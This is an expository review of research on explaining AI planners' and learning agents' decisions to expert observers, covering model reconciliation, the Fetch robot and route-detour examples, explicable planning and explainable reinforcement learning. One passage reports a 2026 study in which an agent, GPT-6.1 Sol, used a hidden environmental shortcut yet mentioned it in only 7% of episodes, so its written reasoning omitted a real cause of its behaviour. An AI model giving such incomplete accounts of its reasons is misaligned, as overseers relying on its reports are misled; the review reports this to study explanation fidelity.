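# Explaining an AI system's decisions to an observer whose knowledge of the task differs from the system's

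## When does a system's decision need explaining to someone who knows the task?

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of how people can come to understand the decisions of AI systems. Its first wave came with expert systems, the rule-based advisory programs of the 1970s and 1980s, and its second came in the 2010s. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of philosophical and psychological research on explanation, Miller (2017) attributes the second wave to evidence that people were slow to adopt AI applications, partly because they did not trust them.

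Much of the research on explaining AI decisions is about explaining them to laypeople. A narrower problem arises when the person also knows the task, sometimes better than the system does, as a chess grandmaster or a driver who has lived in a town for twenty years might. Such a person already has an answer in mind, and the explanation has to address the difference between that answer and the system's. The *system* (or agent) is the AI whose decision is in question, the *observer* is the person who receives the explanation, and an *expert* is an observer with skill and knowledge in the task.

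### The detour

*Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) describes a navigation system that directs a driver heading home off the freeway, along a slower road, and back onto the freeway at the next opportunity. The driver would naturally ask why they shouldn't just stay on the freeway. *Why is My Route Different Today?* (Schild, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example and includes the cause. A street fair twenty blocks away, well beyond the edge of the phone's screen, leads the planner to propose an odd route through a small town. A driver who distrusts the route and ignores it may end up on a complicated drive around the fair.

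The *state* is everything that matters about the situation at one moment, which in this example means where the car is, which roads are open and how fast traffic moves on each. An *action* is driving one stretch of road to the next junction. It has a condition (the stretch is open), an effect (the car is now at the other end) and a *cost*, which this planner measures in minutes. The state, the actions and the goal of getting home make up a *task model*. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to the goal. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, and it is *optimal* if no other plan has a lower cost.

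A *policy* gives an action for every situation, so a driver following one still has an instruction after missing a turn. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, usually produces a policy. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms* (2022), the system is given the possible states and actions but has to learn what each action leads to and what earns reward.

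A *feature* is a single property of a situation, such as a road's speed limit or the hour of the day. A *representation* is the set of features or concepts that a system or person uses to describe the situation. The driver's representation probably includes "the school run" and "that junction where everyone cuts in". A planner built on a neural network may use thousands of numbers learned in training that nobody has named.

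With these terms the question in the heading has a fairly exact answer, which comes from Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. Let S be the system's task model and O the task model that the observer uses to judge the system's plan. Write C(π, S) for the cost of plan π under S, and C\*(S) for the lowest cost that any plan has under S. The plan calls for an explanation when

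C(π, S) = C\*(S), but C(π, O) > C\*(O).

The plan is the best one in the system's model but not in the observer's. Suppose the main road normally takes 10 minutes, the fair has pushed it up to 25, and the detour takes 14. The detour is the fastest route in the planner's model, but it appears to waste four minutes in the driver's model, where the main road still takes 10.

On this definition, whether a decision needs explaining depends on the observer. A driver who has seen the posters for the fair doesn't need an explanation, and Miller warns that a system that explains every decision unprompted risks becoming a distraction as its users learn how it behaves. The system could also avoid the need for an explanation by giving the driver the expected route, which would take eleven minutes longer.

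However, the definition picks out only decisions that look wrong. It misses cases where a system gives the answer an expert expects for a reason the expert would reject, because comparing costs cannot reveal that reason.

### What people know and what machines know

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) represents human and machine knowledge as two overlapping circles. H contains the concepts and knowledge that people have, along with the abilities these make possible, and M contains the same for machines. The overlap, M∩H, is the knowledge they share, H−M is the knowledge only people have, and M−H is the knowledge only machines have. The paper's standard example of M−H is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, an exceptionally strong move that surprised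 both Lee and the commentators.

Three cases in which an expert needs an explanation can be placed on this picture, though not one to a region.

An *atypical solution* is good or optimal by the task's own measure but unlike what experts would choose. *InnoGym* (2025), a benchmark for innovation by AI agents, scores each solution's performance and separately measures how far it is from other solutions, including those already known. An atypical solution performs well and is far from the others. Move 37 is atypical because of an idea in M−H. The detour around the fair is also atypical, but it involves no new idea, only a fact about traffic that any driver would understand at once.

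In a *missed known solution*, experts know a solution that the system fails to find or use. The system may lack the knowledge needed to produce it (H−M), or it may share that knowledge but not reach the solution in its search. *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers* (Samson and Sumi, 2019) reports on 65 trips by 17 drivers, mostly from the Philippines and Japan, who left the recommended route on 53 of those trips. One of their reasons was that the recommendation lacked local context. With only 17 volunteers, recruited by word of mouth, the study can't establish how common this is among drivers in general, but it does show competent people overruling a planner based on knowledge the planner lacked.

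The remaining case is a system that relies on *features too complex to inspect*. AlphaZero, the program that Schut and colleagues study, learned chess by playing against itself, and some layers of its network use 16,384 numbers to represent a position. It may choose a move that any grandmaster would play, which puts the move in the overlap, but the features that produced the move are still outside it. This case can therefore occur with either of the others, or when nobody disagrees about the decision.

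The circles are useful, with two cautions. First, Schut and colleagues rightly put the word "know" in quotation marks, since a system's task model can be mistaken. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati point out in *Human-Aware Planning Revisited* that a system can explain only in terms of what it takes to be true. An expert who sees an unfamiliar decision can't tell from the decision alone whether it comes from knowledge only the machine has or from an error. Second, Schut and colleagues name three possible origins of superhuman ability: raw computation, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and new knowledge. They set aside raw computation, but it matters a good deal for explanation.

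### Four sources of disagreement

The fair example involves a difference in *facts*. The observer may also be wrong about which actions are possible, what they require, or how much time or other resources they use. Supplying the missing fact addresses the difference, but most of the difficulty is in identifying which fact that is. For example, traffic differs from its normal level on many roads at any time, and hardly any of those differences affect one driver's route.

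A difference in *concepts* is harder to fix. Suppose a learned planner has a feature that takes high values on streets where delivery vans double-park on wet weekday mornings. No driver has a word for this, so telling a driver that the feature's value is 0.83 doesn't help. This is a *vocabulary mismatch*, in which the system's features do not correspond to any terms the observer uses. Someone has to translate the feature into familiar terms or teach the observer a new one. *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (2021) argues that any list of shared concepts will usually start out incomplete, and that for a superhuman system the human vocabulary may not be enough for a helpful explanation at all.

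People's *goals* may also differ from what the system optimises. Navigation apps are designed on the assumption that drivers want the fastest route. In a web survey by Pfleging and colleagues, which Samson and Sumi cite, 49.1% of respondents choosing a route home from work on a mock navigation screen took the fuel-efficient one and only 18.4% the fastest. Samson and Sumi's own drivers often stuck to familiar roads unless the trip was urgent. More traffic data won't persuade a driver who prefers another route, because the driver may already accept every figure. The explanation has to state what the system was optimising for. The driver may then understand the decision and still reject it, which is a reasonable outcome.

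Finally, the two sides may differ in their *ability to reason* from the same facts. Both players in a chess game know all the rules and see the whole board, yet only one of them finds the winning move. Schild and colleagues observe that whether a route is optimal can depend on information from all over the network, and that people are much worse at judging this than at judging the meaning of a text or a picture. A driver who knew the travel time of every street in the city still could not confirm that the detour was best. A shorter or simpler argument would help, such as a direct comparison with the one route the driver had in mind.

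These sources can combine. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning systems that work with people, calls the last one inferential asymmetry and notes that a system may have to address it as well as correct differences between the two task models. The system's policy may also first need translating into the user's terms. Schut and colleagues suspect a mixture in chess as well. AlphaZero weighs concepts differently from human players, for example by attaching less importance to material. It also has a different objective, since it was trained to find the best move, while human players may choose moves with a tired or weaker opponent in mind.

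When a decision needs explaining for more than one reason, the order in which the explanation addresses them matters. If a decisive fact is represented only in the system's own features, the explanation has to establish a shared vocabulary for those features before it can state the fact.

Some of the formal work simplifies the problem by leaving out some sources of difference. Chakraborti and colleagues count the goal as part of the task model, so differences in facts and goals become a single kind. They also assume that both models are written in the same formal language, which rules out a mismatch of concepts, and that the person can plan as well as the machine, which rules out a difference in reasoning power. These assumptions are sensible for isolating one problem, but a driver who sees an unexpected detour can't tell whether it comes from a difference in facts, goals, concepts or reasoning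 power.

### Why the system's own reasoning may not help

One way to explain a decision is to show the observer how the system reached it. For a route planner, this would be a *trace*, a log of the junctions it examined and the travel times it compared. Chakraborti and colleagues call this kind of explanation a "soliloquy", in which the system justifies its plan in terms of its own task model. It is accurate, and it helps a debugger who knows the system's internals, but few other people. In an empirical follow-up under the same main title, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues distinguish *how* from *why*. A trace shows how an algorithm reached its result, but the observer usually wants to know why the decision is right, given what the system takes to be true.

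Being an expert in the task does not make someone an expert in the system. A chess grandmaster has no special insight into 16,384 activations. Even a readable trace does not single out the facts that the observer lacks. The log records that the main road takes 25 minutes, but this is one of thousands of entries, and nothing marks it as the one number that contradicts what the driver believes. Miller argues more generally that extracting and displaying a chain of causes is causal attribution, which a person might use to build an explanation but which is not itself an explanation.

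When a system writes out its reasoning in ordinary language, anyone can read it, but the explanation may have low *fidelity*, meaning that it doesn't accurately reflect what produced the decision. *Beyond the Task* (2026) tested four AI agents that had to find items for an owner in surroundings where a regular pattern gave away the right room. With the pattern present, GPT-6.1 Sol went first to the correct room 23 percentage points more often and needed 23% fewer steps. It stated the shortcut in only 7% of episodes, so an observer who relied on its account would nearly always have missed a cause of its behaviour. Gemini 4 Argon stated the shortcut in 67% of episodes, so the omission is not inevitable.

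### What people expect of an explanation

If a full record of causes is the wrong account to offer, it helps to know how people explain events to one another. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, focusing on everyday explanations of particular events, and identified three properties that have since shaped much of the work on explaining AI systems.

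Explanations are *contrastive*. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, often without stating the alternative, called the *foil*. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may mean rather than leave it shut, or rather than turn on the air conditioning. "Because she was hot" answers the first question but not the second, since being hot is a reason to do either. Contrast also makes explaining easier. Miller imagines a program that classifies images of insects and spiders. To explain why it labelled a picture a beetle rather than a spider, the program only needs to cite the six legs. Flies also have six legs, so it would have to cite something else to explain why it didn't choose a fly, perhaps the number of eyes. An expert observer nearly always has a foil, namely what the expert would have done.

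Explanations are also *selected*. A short story about a fatal car accident that psychologists have used in experiments contains over 20 events and 30 causes, but people who explain the accident mention very few of them. People prefer to cite abnormal causes. They say the space shuttle Challenger exploded "because of faulty seals", not because there was oxygen in the atmosphere, although the explosion needed both.

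Schild and colleagues use a small numerical example to show what selection means for a route. A direct road takes 100 minutes. The alternative takes 98, with 49 minutes on any one of several parallel roads and 49 on a single connecting road. Traffic then raises each 49 to 51, so the direct road is faster. One could explain this by listing the delay on each parallel road, but the delay on the connecting road is enough by itself, because it raises the alternative to 100 minutes, no faster than the direct road. In their real example, from Seattle, the whole explanation is that traffic is heavy on the Route 520 bridge, so the driver should take I-90.

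Explanations are also *social*, meaning that the explainer fits them to what the listener already believes. Miller describes an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues in which participants read a police report on George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight. They then explained the assault to a partner who, they were told, knew about George's character, the circumstances of the fight, or neither. Participants chose causes that they thought the partner had not heard, so their explanations of the same event differed, though all of them could be true.

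This last property is the hardest for a machine to satisfy, because the machine must estimate the observer's *mental model*, which is the observer's picture of the task and of how the system handles it. Chakraborti and colleagues turn all three properties into conditions on a planner's explanation. The explanation must correct the observer's mental model (social), with as few corrections as possible (selected), until the system's plan is better than every alternative under the corrected model (contrastive). This procedure, which they call model reconciliation, is designed for an observer who lacks facts that the system has.

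## What must an explanation contain when the observer lacks facts the system has?

Model reconciliation corrects the observer's task model and leaves the system's plan unchanged. Most of the theory concerns how many corrections are enough.

S is again the system's task model, and O is the observer's. Chakraborti and colleagues break each model into single facts about the starting state, the goal, and the conditions, effects and costs of actions. An explanation E is a set of edits to O, each adding a fact from S that O lacks or deleting a fact that S does not contain. Every edit must therefore agree with S, which rules out convenient falsehoods.

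Write O + E for the observer's model after the edits. The explanation is *complete* when

C(π, O + E) = C\*(O + E).

In other words, once the observer accepts the corrections, no plan looks better than the system's. For the detour, E can be the single fact that the main road takes 25 minutes today. In the corrected model, the detour takes 14 minutes and no other route is faster.

Completeness is a demanding standard because it covers every alternative. *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021) separates the question "Why this plan?" from the narrower "Why not that other plan?". When the observer names a specific alternative, called a foil, the system's plan only has to work in the corrected model and cost less there than the foil, so the explanation can require fewer facts. If the driver asks only about the main road, the planner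 can ignore the driver's false beliefs about a third route.

The standard also matters when a plan is better than the observer thought possible. Suppose a robot takes a shortcut through a collapsed wall that the observer thinks is still standing. Telling the observer about the collapse shows that the route is possible, but Sreedharan and colleagues point out that this may not be enough, because the observer's remaining errors can make an even better plan look available.

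### The robot that tucks its arm

The standard example is Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. People who work with Fetch can't tell this by looking at it. Sreedharan and colleagues include a photograph of a Fetch with a fractured head.

A robot must carry a block from one location to another, and each action costs 1. In the robot's model, S, moving requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The cheapest plan therefore has four actions: pick up the block, tuck the arm, move, and put down the block. In the observer's model, O, moving has neither requirement and tucking affects only the arm, so the tuck is unnecessary and the cheapest plan has three actions. The robot's plan costs 4 in both models, but it is the cheapest plan only in S.

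The explanation only needs to tell the observer that the robot's arm must be tucked for it to move. The three-action plan then fails, and the robot's four-action plan is as short as any that works. The observer is still wrong about the torso, but for now this makes no difference.

A fact left out of the explanation may matter later. Suppose the observer reads in the manual, correctly, that moving also requires a lowered torso. The robot's plan now looks wrong again, because the observer still thinks that tucking leaves the torso where it is and that the robot needs a separate crouching action. The shortest plan in the observer's model now has five actions, and the robot's four-action plan looks impossible.

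Chakraborti and colleagues prevent this with a two-line explanation: tucking the arm also lowers the torso, and moving requires a lowered torso. The observer's optimal plan again has four actions. The only remaining difference between the models is that moving requires a tucked arm. Learning this can't make the robot's plan suboptimal, because the plan already tucks the arm. Such an explanation is *monotonic*, meaning that the plan stays optimal no matter how many of the remaining differences the observer learns later.

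An observer who has heard those two facts could also plan to do the task in four actions by crouching without tucking, since nothing in the corrected model requires a tucked arm yet. A plan that ties for the fewest actions is still optimal under the definition, so the explanation passes, but a person might reasonably ask why the robot tucked its arm. The explanation could instead state that tucking lowers the torso and that moving requires a tucked arm. That pair is also monotonic, and it leaves no four-action plan without a tuck. In the theory, the two pairs are equally good because they have the same length, but people may not see them that way. Sreedharan and colleagues mention their earlier study in which participants preferred some logically equivalent explanations to others, in particular those about the effects of actions.

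### Four requirements

Chakraborti and colleagues set four requirements for an explanation: completeness, monotonicity, conciseness and computability. *Conciseness* means that the explanation has few edits, a rough measure of how easily a person can understand it. *Computability* means that the system can work out the explanation without too much effort. An explanation that is easy to compute may be hard to understand, so they compare several types.

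| Type | What the observer hears | Complete | Concise | Monotonic | Easy to compute | Facts in the Fetch example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan patch | Every difference about the actions in the plan | No | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |
| Model patch | Every difference | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Minimally complete | The smallest complete set | Yes | Yes | No | Uncertain | 1 |
| Minimally monotonic | The smallest monotonic set | Yes | Yes | Yes | Uncertain | 2 |

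A plan patch covers only the actions in the plan, which are the ones the observer is asking about, so it can miss the fact that explains the choice. In the detour example, that fact concerns the main road, which isn't in the plan. A plan patch would correct any mistaken beliefs the driver had about the slower road but would leave out the fair. Plan patches can also be long. In tests on a planetary rover task, they contained nine or ten of the ten differences between the models and still could not guarantee that the plan would look optimal.

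A model patch is always complete because it changes the observer's model, O, into the system's model, S. But if the system is a planner with traffic data on a whole city, the patch would be too long for the observer to read.

The choice between the two minimal types depends on how long the observer will interact with the system. The shortest complete explanation is enough for a driver passing through town once. Someone who works beside a Fetch robot every day will learn more facts over time, and each one could reopen a question that an earlier explanation had answered.

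### Searching for the shortest explanation

Each extra difference doubles the number of possible sets of corrections. Three differences give eight sets, which a person can check by hand, but ten give 1,024.

Chakraborti and colleagues use A\*, a standard search algorithm, but each point in their search is a whole task model. The search begins with the observer's model and an empty explanation, then tries single corrections, pairs, and larger sets. It runs a planner on each corrected model to find an optimal plan, and it stops at the first model in which the system's plan is optimal. Because smaller sets are tried first, the corrections that produced this model are the shortest complete explanation. To save time, the search prioritizes corrections that concern an action in the system's plan or in the plan the observer would currently expect, because a correction that affects neither plan can't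 change which is better.

The search for a monotonic explanation instead starts from the system's model, as if the observer already knew everything, and looks for the largest set of facts it can safely leave out. If leaving out some set of facts makes another plan look better, the search can skip every larger set that contains it. On four problems in BlocksWorld, a standard block-stacking test task, this reduced the number of models examined from 1,024 to between 32 and 128.

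The tests used observer models made by randomly deleting conditions and effects from the system's model. In BlocksWorld, with ten differences between the two models, the shortest complete explanation had two or three facts and the monotonic one had three to five. The rover task needed one or two of ten. However, a delivery task called Logistics needed four or five out of five, so the observer had to hear nearly everything. How much an explanation can leave out evidently depends a lot on the task. Random deletions may also be a poor stand-in for real ignorance, since people's errors probably cluster around the things they can't see.

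Running time is the larger difficulty. For one BlocksWorld problem, the search took about 18 seconds with three differences, 109 with five, 600 with seven and 6,850 (nearly two hours) with ten. Another problem with ten differences took only 48 seconds. The search spends most of its time finding an optimal plan for every corrected model.

A faster version replaces that step with simple checks. In the corrected model, the system's plan must work, every action in it must serve some purpose, and either the plan must have a lower cost than before or the observer's expected plan must fail. On two Logistics problems, this version took a little over a third of the time. But it returned only three of the five facts needed for a complete explanation, so another plan would still have looked better to the observer.

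### How people explain plans, and when they ask

The theory assumes that people reason about plans in roughly the way a planner does. Chakraborti and colleagues tested this assumption in a user study, published in 2019, with a mock search-and-rescue task. A robot is inside a damaged building, and its human commander is outside with a map from before the disaster. Rubble has blocked some corridors, and collapsed walls have opened others. The robot's and commander's models differ only in the map, so participants needed no knowledge of robots.

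In the first part, participants took the robot's role. They saw the true map, a plan and their teammate's outdated map. They marked corrections on the outdated map to convince the teammate that the plan was correct and the best available. Each participant explained 12 plans. Ten of the 22 participants were also told to use as little information as they could.

Participants without a limit mostly marked every difference, while those who had to be brief mostly produced the shortest complete explanation. Very few in either group gave a plan patch. The researchers had predicted that both groups would leave out irrelevant details. These results count slightly against the view that people naturally select a few causes when they explain something. The researchers suggest that marking everything took little effort because the maps were small and nobody was short of time. If so, people are brief when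 communicating takes effort, and a system should consider that effort before it shortens an explanation.

The instructions told participants to annotate a map, so the study can't show that people would correct someone's model unprompted. Most participants agreed that the corrections were necessary, but they were less sure that the corrections were sufficient, and many added notes. Some compared the cost of the plan with that of an alternative, or argued against one route. Others left out facts that the teammate could work out after watching the robot. For example, a commander who sees the robot drive through a supposedly blocked corridor doesn't need to be told it is clear.

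In the second part, 27 people took the commander's role and judged plans on the same 12 maps. They had to decide whether each plan was the best possible or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for asking for an explanation. They could also skip a map without penalty. The researchers warned them that they would lose 400 points for accepting an impossible plan, though none of the plans was impossible. Points counted towards a cash bonus.

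Participants who asked for an explanation mostly judged the plan correctly, even with plan patches, where the right answer on some maps was that the plan worked but might not be the best. They could apparently tell a complete explanation from an incomplete one, which is good evidence that the distinction is meaningful to people. The results are weaker evidence that the explanations helped, because the analysis of correct answers left out everyone who judged a plan without asking for an explanation.

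The theory's predictions of when people want an explanation fit the results less well. According to the theory, people should ask for one whenever the plan is not optimal on their own map, and only then. But they did not ask in about 40% of the cases where they should have, and they asked in about a third of the cases where the plan was optimal. So they were roughly twice as likely to ask when the plan was not optimal (about 60% versus a third), but this condition is far from fully predicting whether they ask.

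The researchers attribute the missing requests mainly to limits on people's reasoning, since someone who doesn't notice the shorter route has nothing to ask about. They attribute the unnecessary requests to the scoring, which made people cautious, and to the effort of checking a plan. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2018), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that participants seemed to fall into two groups, one much more cautious than the other, so a single rule about when to explain would probably suit neither group.

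An observer may need an explanation even if they don't ask for one. A commander who overlooks the shorter route won't ask about it, but still has a wrong map and may send a second team down a blocked corridor.

### Choosing a plan the observer expects

Sending the driver home by the main road would be an example of *explicable planning*, in which the system looks for a plan that works in its own model and is close to optimal in the observer's. This is impossible when, for example, rubble blocks the corridor that the commander expects the robot to use.

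Acting as the observer expects, where possible, can take many extra actions. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a Mars rover with upgraded storage and a Martian who has only seen how the rover behaved before the upgrade. To send a picture of a target, the rover only needs to take the picture. To satisfy the Martian, it would need six actions instead of one, because it would first have to collect a soil sample, report on it, drop it, collect a rock sample and report on that. Explaining the upgrade could take up to six corrections to the Martian's beliefs about the rover.

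Their planner weighs the two costs against each other. It considers plans that work in S and are optimal in O + E, and chooses the plan and explanation that minimise

|E| + α × (C(π, S) − C\*(S)).

Here |E| is the number of corrections, the bracket is the extra cost of departing from the system's best plan, and α is the weight given to that cost. When α is zero, the system picks the plan that needs the fewest corrections, regardless of cost. When α is large enough, it keeps its best plan and explains it with as few corrections as possible.

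Recommending the detour takes one correction, so its total is 1. Recommending the main road takes no correction but wastes 11 minutes, so its total is 11α. The planner should recommend the detour and explain it whenever α is above 1/11, that is, whenever 11 minutes of driving count for more than one correction to the driver.

On the rescue maps, the robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and took an average of 2.5 corrections to explain. Compromise plans had an average cost of 8.5 and took one correction, and plans that needed no explanation had an average cost of 16. The averages come from different mixes of maps, so the ratios are rough, but conforming to the commander's expectations clearly raised the plan cost substantially. Before the explanation, the compromise plans looked just as suboptimal to the commander as the robot's best plans, and participants asked about both at similar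 rates.

*Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) goes further and treats telling the observer something as one more action in the plan, with its own cost. In its rescue example, an ordinary move costs 10. The robot's best route has eight moves, for a cost of 80, and needs two statements, one about a clear corridor and one about a blocked corridor. Another route goes through a door and costs 100. The commander thinks the door is locked but will see it open, so the robot only has to mention the blocked corridor. If each statement costs 1, the totals are 82 and 101, and the robot takes its best route. If each statement costs 100, they are 280 and 200, and the robot goes through the door.

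This approach lets an ordinary planner decide what to do and what to say at the same time, without searching over whole models. With a limit of 30 minutes per problem, it solved 39 of 75 test problems, while an approximate version of the earlier search solved 22.

Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that their formula leaves out the effort of understanding an explanation or a strange plan. It also treats each decision separately. A driver who hears about the fair once will understand tomorrow's detour as well, but if the planner never mentions the fair and recommends the main road instead, the driver loses 11 minutes every day. For people who use a system regularly, this seems to me to favour explaining more often than the formula suggests.

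### When the answer is that no plan exists

The same approach can explain a refusal. If the observer thinks a task is possible but the system finds no plan for it, the explanation has to correct O until no plan works in O either.

*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) addresses this question for hybrid systems, which combine separate steps with quantities that change continuously. In the main example, a warehouse robot has to carry a box across a grid of cells. Its battery starts with 10 units and loses 2 per unit of time in an ordinary cell, but 4 in a cell with spilled oil. The person doesn't know about the oil or about some of the obstacles.

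The person first expects a route through the charging station. The system reports that one of the cells on this route contains an obstacle. The person then thinks of another route to the charger that avoids obstacles but crosses the oil. The battery would run out before the robot reached the charger, so the system points out the oily cells. This continues until no route in the person's model seems to work.

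For each route, the method first ignores the battery and checks whether the robot's map contains the same connections between cells. If a connection is missing, that is the explanation. Otherwise, the method checks the battery, starting with the person's figures. A route that fails on those figures needs no explanation, because the person would not expect it to work either. If it fails only on the robot's figures, a solver finds a minimal set of constraints that can't all hold, and these identify the stretch of the route that causes the failure.

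Explaining why a single route fails took 0.2 seconds on average, which is fast enough for conversation when the observer has a particular route in mind. Ruling out every route took much longer, up to 13,119 seconds (about 3.6 hours) in a case with 98,862 candidate routes, and few people would want to read the full proof. Sarwar's tests measured only the computation, not whether anyone understood the result.

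Another recent approach drops the explicit observer model. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) argues that users of assistive robots can't realistically be expected to supply their whole mental model. Its method gives a language model the user's question and the robot's own data, such as its database of objects, and has it predict where the user's mental model differs from the robot's. The explanation can then address any difference, including a wrong belief about where things are, even if no optimal plan depends on it. However, the method can't guarantee that an explanation is complete, because completeness is a property of O + E, and without an explicit O the system has no corrected model in which to test its plan.

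### What the method takes for granted

The original method requires the system to have the observer's task model. This is reasonable in the rescue scenario, where everyone starts with the same blueprint, but much less reasonable when a stranger uses a navigation app. If the system wrongly treats the driver as already knowing about the fair, the shortest explanation will leave out the one fact the driver needs. Sreedharan and colleagues reduce this risk by seeking an explanation that works for every model the observer might plausibly have. Such an explanation may contain facts that a particular observer already knows, and the system must still determine which models are plausible.

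The method also needs a shared formal language and an observer who plans as well as the system. The missing requests in the user study suggest that people often don't plan that well. Sreedharan and colleagues propose a looser test, in which the system's plan only has to come within some margin of the best plan in O + E. This test fits people better, but someone has to choose the margin.

The most consequential assumption is that the system's model, S, is right, and nothing in the procedure tests it. If a faulty traffic feed reports a fair that ended last night, the planner will still produce a short, complete and monotonic explanation, but it will be false. A driver who has just come from that street has the better model, yet the procedure only edits the driver's model, O, to match S. Sreedharan and colleagues allow for a wider dialogue in which the system revises its own model, but model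 reconciliation as they define it has no step for this.

Finally, the method needs a task model that lists what each action requires and does, so that the system can compare its model with the observer's, fact by fact. An engineer can write such a list for Fetch, but a system that learned its behaviour by trial and error may have only a policy and no list of facts.

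## How can the source of a surprise be found when the system learned by trial and error?

Many agents that learn by trial and error are *model-free*: they learn which action leads to the most reward in each situation without learning to predict how the action changes the world. A taxi agent that often ran out of fuel in training will learn to visit a fuel station first, but it may have no representation of the fact that driving requires fuel. *Model-based* agents do learn to predict the next situation, but they usually do so with a neural network, which people can't read as a list of conditions and effects.

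Such an agent's task is usually described mathematically as a *Markov decision process*. In Bekkemoen's review *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* (2023), this consists of states, actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor. The transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the reward function R(s, a) gives the reward for taking action a in state s. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a fare worth 20 three steps away counts for 0.9³ × 20, or about 14.6. The agent tries to find the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of its discounted rewards.

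The people who built the agent's environment often know some of its rules, such as which features make up a state and which conditions an action requires. An explanation can use that knowledge even if the agent doesn't.

### Changing the task until the surprise disappears

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms*, by Finkelstein and colleagues, distinguishes three roles. The *actor* is the learning agent, and the *observer* expects it to behave in a certain way. The *explainer* is a program, possibly part of the agent. It has a model of the environment, which may be incomplete, and a list of changes it can make to that model, called *transforms*.

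The observer's expectation is an *anticipated policy*, which gives the action they expect in some of the states. It can be as simple as "I thought the taxi would head for the passenger."

The explainer here edits the system's environment until the system does what the observer expected, whereas model reconciliation edits the observer's model. The explainer needs only the expected behaviour, which is much easier for a person to supply than their model of the task.

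In the paper's main example, a taxi moves around a grid with walls. It receives a small penalty for each action and a large reward for dropping off its single passenger. The observer expects it to drive towards the passenger, but it goes somewhere else first.

The explainer first changes the model so that the taxi can drive through walls, and trains the agent again. The new policy still doesn't match the expected one, so not knowing about the walls can't by itself explain the observer's surprise. The explainer then restores the walls and lets the taxi move whatever its fuel level. After retraining, the taxi heads straight for the passenger. The observer was probably surprised by the original stop at the fuel station because they didn't know that the taxi needs fuel.

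This conclusion is only probable because an observer who knows about fuel but thinks the tank is full would expect the same route. We can't tell these two observers apart from the anticipated policy, although one needs to be told about a rule and the other about the fuel gauge.

The formal test is as follows. Let M be the real environment and M′ the changed one, and let π′ be the policy that the agent learns in M′. The policy π′ *satisfies* the anticipated policy π̃ if, for every state s in which π̃ gives an action,

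π′(φ(s)) = ψ(π̃(s)).

The functions φ and ψ translate states and actions of M into those of M′. If the transform leaves the states and actions unchanged, the condition means that the agent takes the expected action wherever the observer expected one. The explainer looks for the set of transforms that meets the condition and changes the environment least. In the experiments, the size of a change was the number of single elements it altered.

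### What each change would reveal

Each kind of transform corresponds to a different mistake that the observer may have made.

| Change to the environment | Example | What the observer may have believed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a condition of an action | The taxi moves without fuel | The action has no such condition |
| Add a condition | The taxi must refuel before every pickup | A condition exists when it doesn't |
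| Ignore what an action makes false | Driving never empties the tank | The action leaves that fact unchanged |
| Keep only the likeliest outcome | A walker on a frozen lake never slips | The action always works |
| Let the agent choose the outcome | The walker decides where a slip ends | The agent controls what is really chance |
| Drop a feature from the state | The fuel level disappears | The feature doesn't matter |
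| Let agents share a space | Two taxis occupy one cell | Vehicles can't get in each other's way |

Someone has to choose this list carefully. Finkelstein and colleagues acknowledge that some mapping of states and actions can make any policy satisfy any other, so an unrestricted explainer could "explain" anything. The observer also has to find the changes meaningful.

Two transforms that seem to express the same ignorance can have different effects. Dropping the fuel level merges states that differ only in fuel, and the merged state gets a weighted average of their transition probabilities. If a full and an empty tank have equal weight, attempts to move succeed half the time. A person who has never thought about fuel would not expect this, so removing the requirement that moving needs fuel represents that person's belief better.

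### The cost of retraining

Like the search in model reconciliation, the basic search tries the smallest changes first. It finds the smallest explanation if each added transform increases the distance from the real environment by its own fixed amount.

Each set of transforms requires training a new agent. With 20 transforms and the experiments' limit of three per explanation, there are 1,350 possible sets. Agents in the experiments trained for 600,000 to 1,000,000 episodes (complete attempts at the task) in each environment.

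The researchers compared the basic search with two faster versions. The first starts from the policy the agent has already learned and updates it near the change before moving outwards. If the explainer removes one wall, for instance, the agent first relearns what to do in the cells beside it. The second version does the same and also tests transforms in groups. If removing all the walls doesn't change how well the agent matches the expectation, the search doesn't test removing each wall separately. Testing in groups saves a lot of training but can miss the smallest explanation.

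They tested the three methods in 12 environments, including the taxi, a slippery frozen lake, several block and puzzle tasks, and two multi-agent tasks. The basic search matched the anticipated policies best, but the version with groups was the fastest overall. In Triangle Tireworld, the basic search took more than seven times as long as the version with groups. The version with groups still reached an 84% match in its worst single-agent environment, and in the multi-agent tasks its match was at most 10% lower than the basic search's.

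The paper does not make entirely clear what the 84% measures. The main text defines the score as the share of states in which the agent's action agrees with the anticipated one, but a chart caption describes it as the share of cases in which the search found a satisfying policy. If the main text's definition is correct, the agent could still surprise the observer in about one state in six, so the result would not count as an explanation under the paper's definition.

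More importantly, the observers were simulated rather than human. Each had an incomplete model of the environment, for example one without the walls or the fuel condition, and a planning program worked out the best behaviour in that model. The experiments therefore show how well a search can reproduce an expected behaviour, but they don't measure human understanding. Evaluation without people is common in the field. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) covers 238 papers, of which only 55 included a user study.

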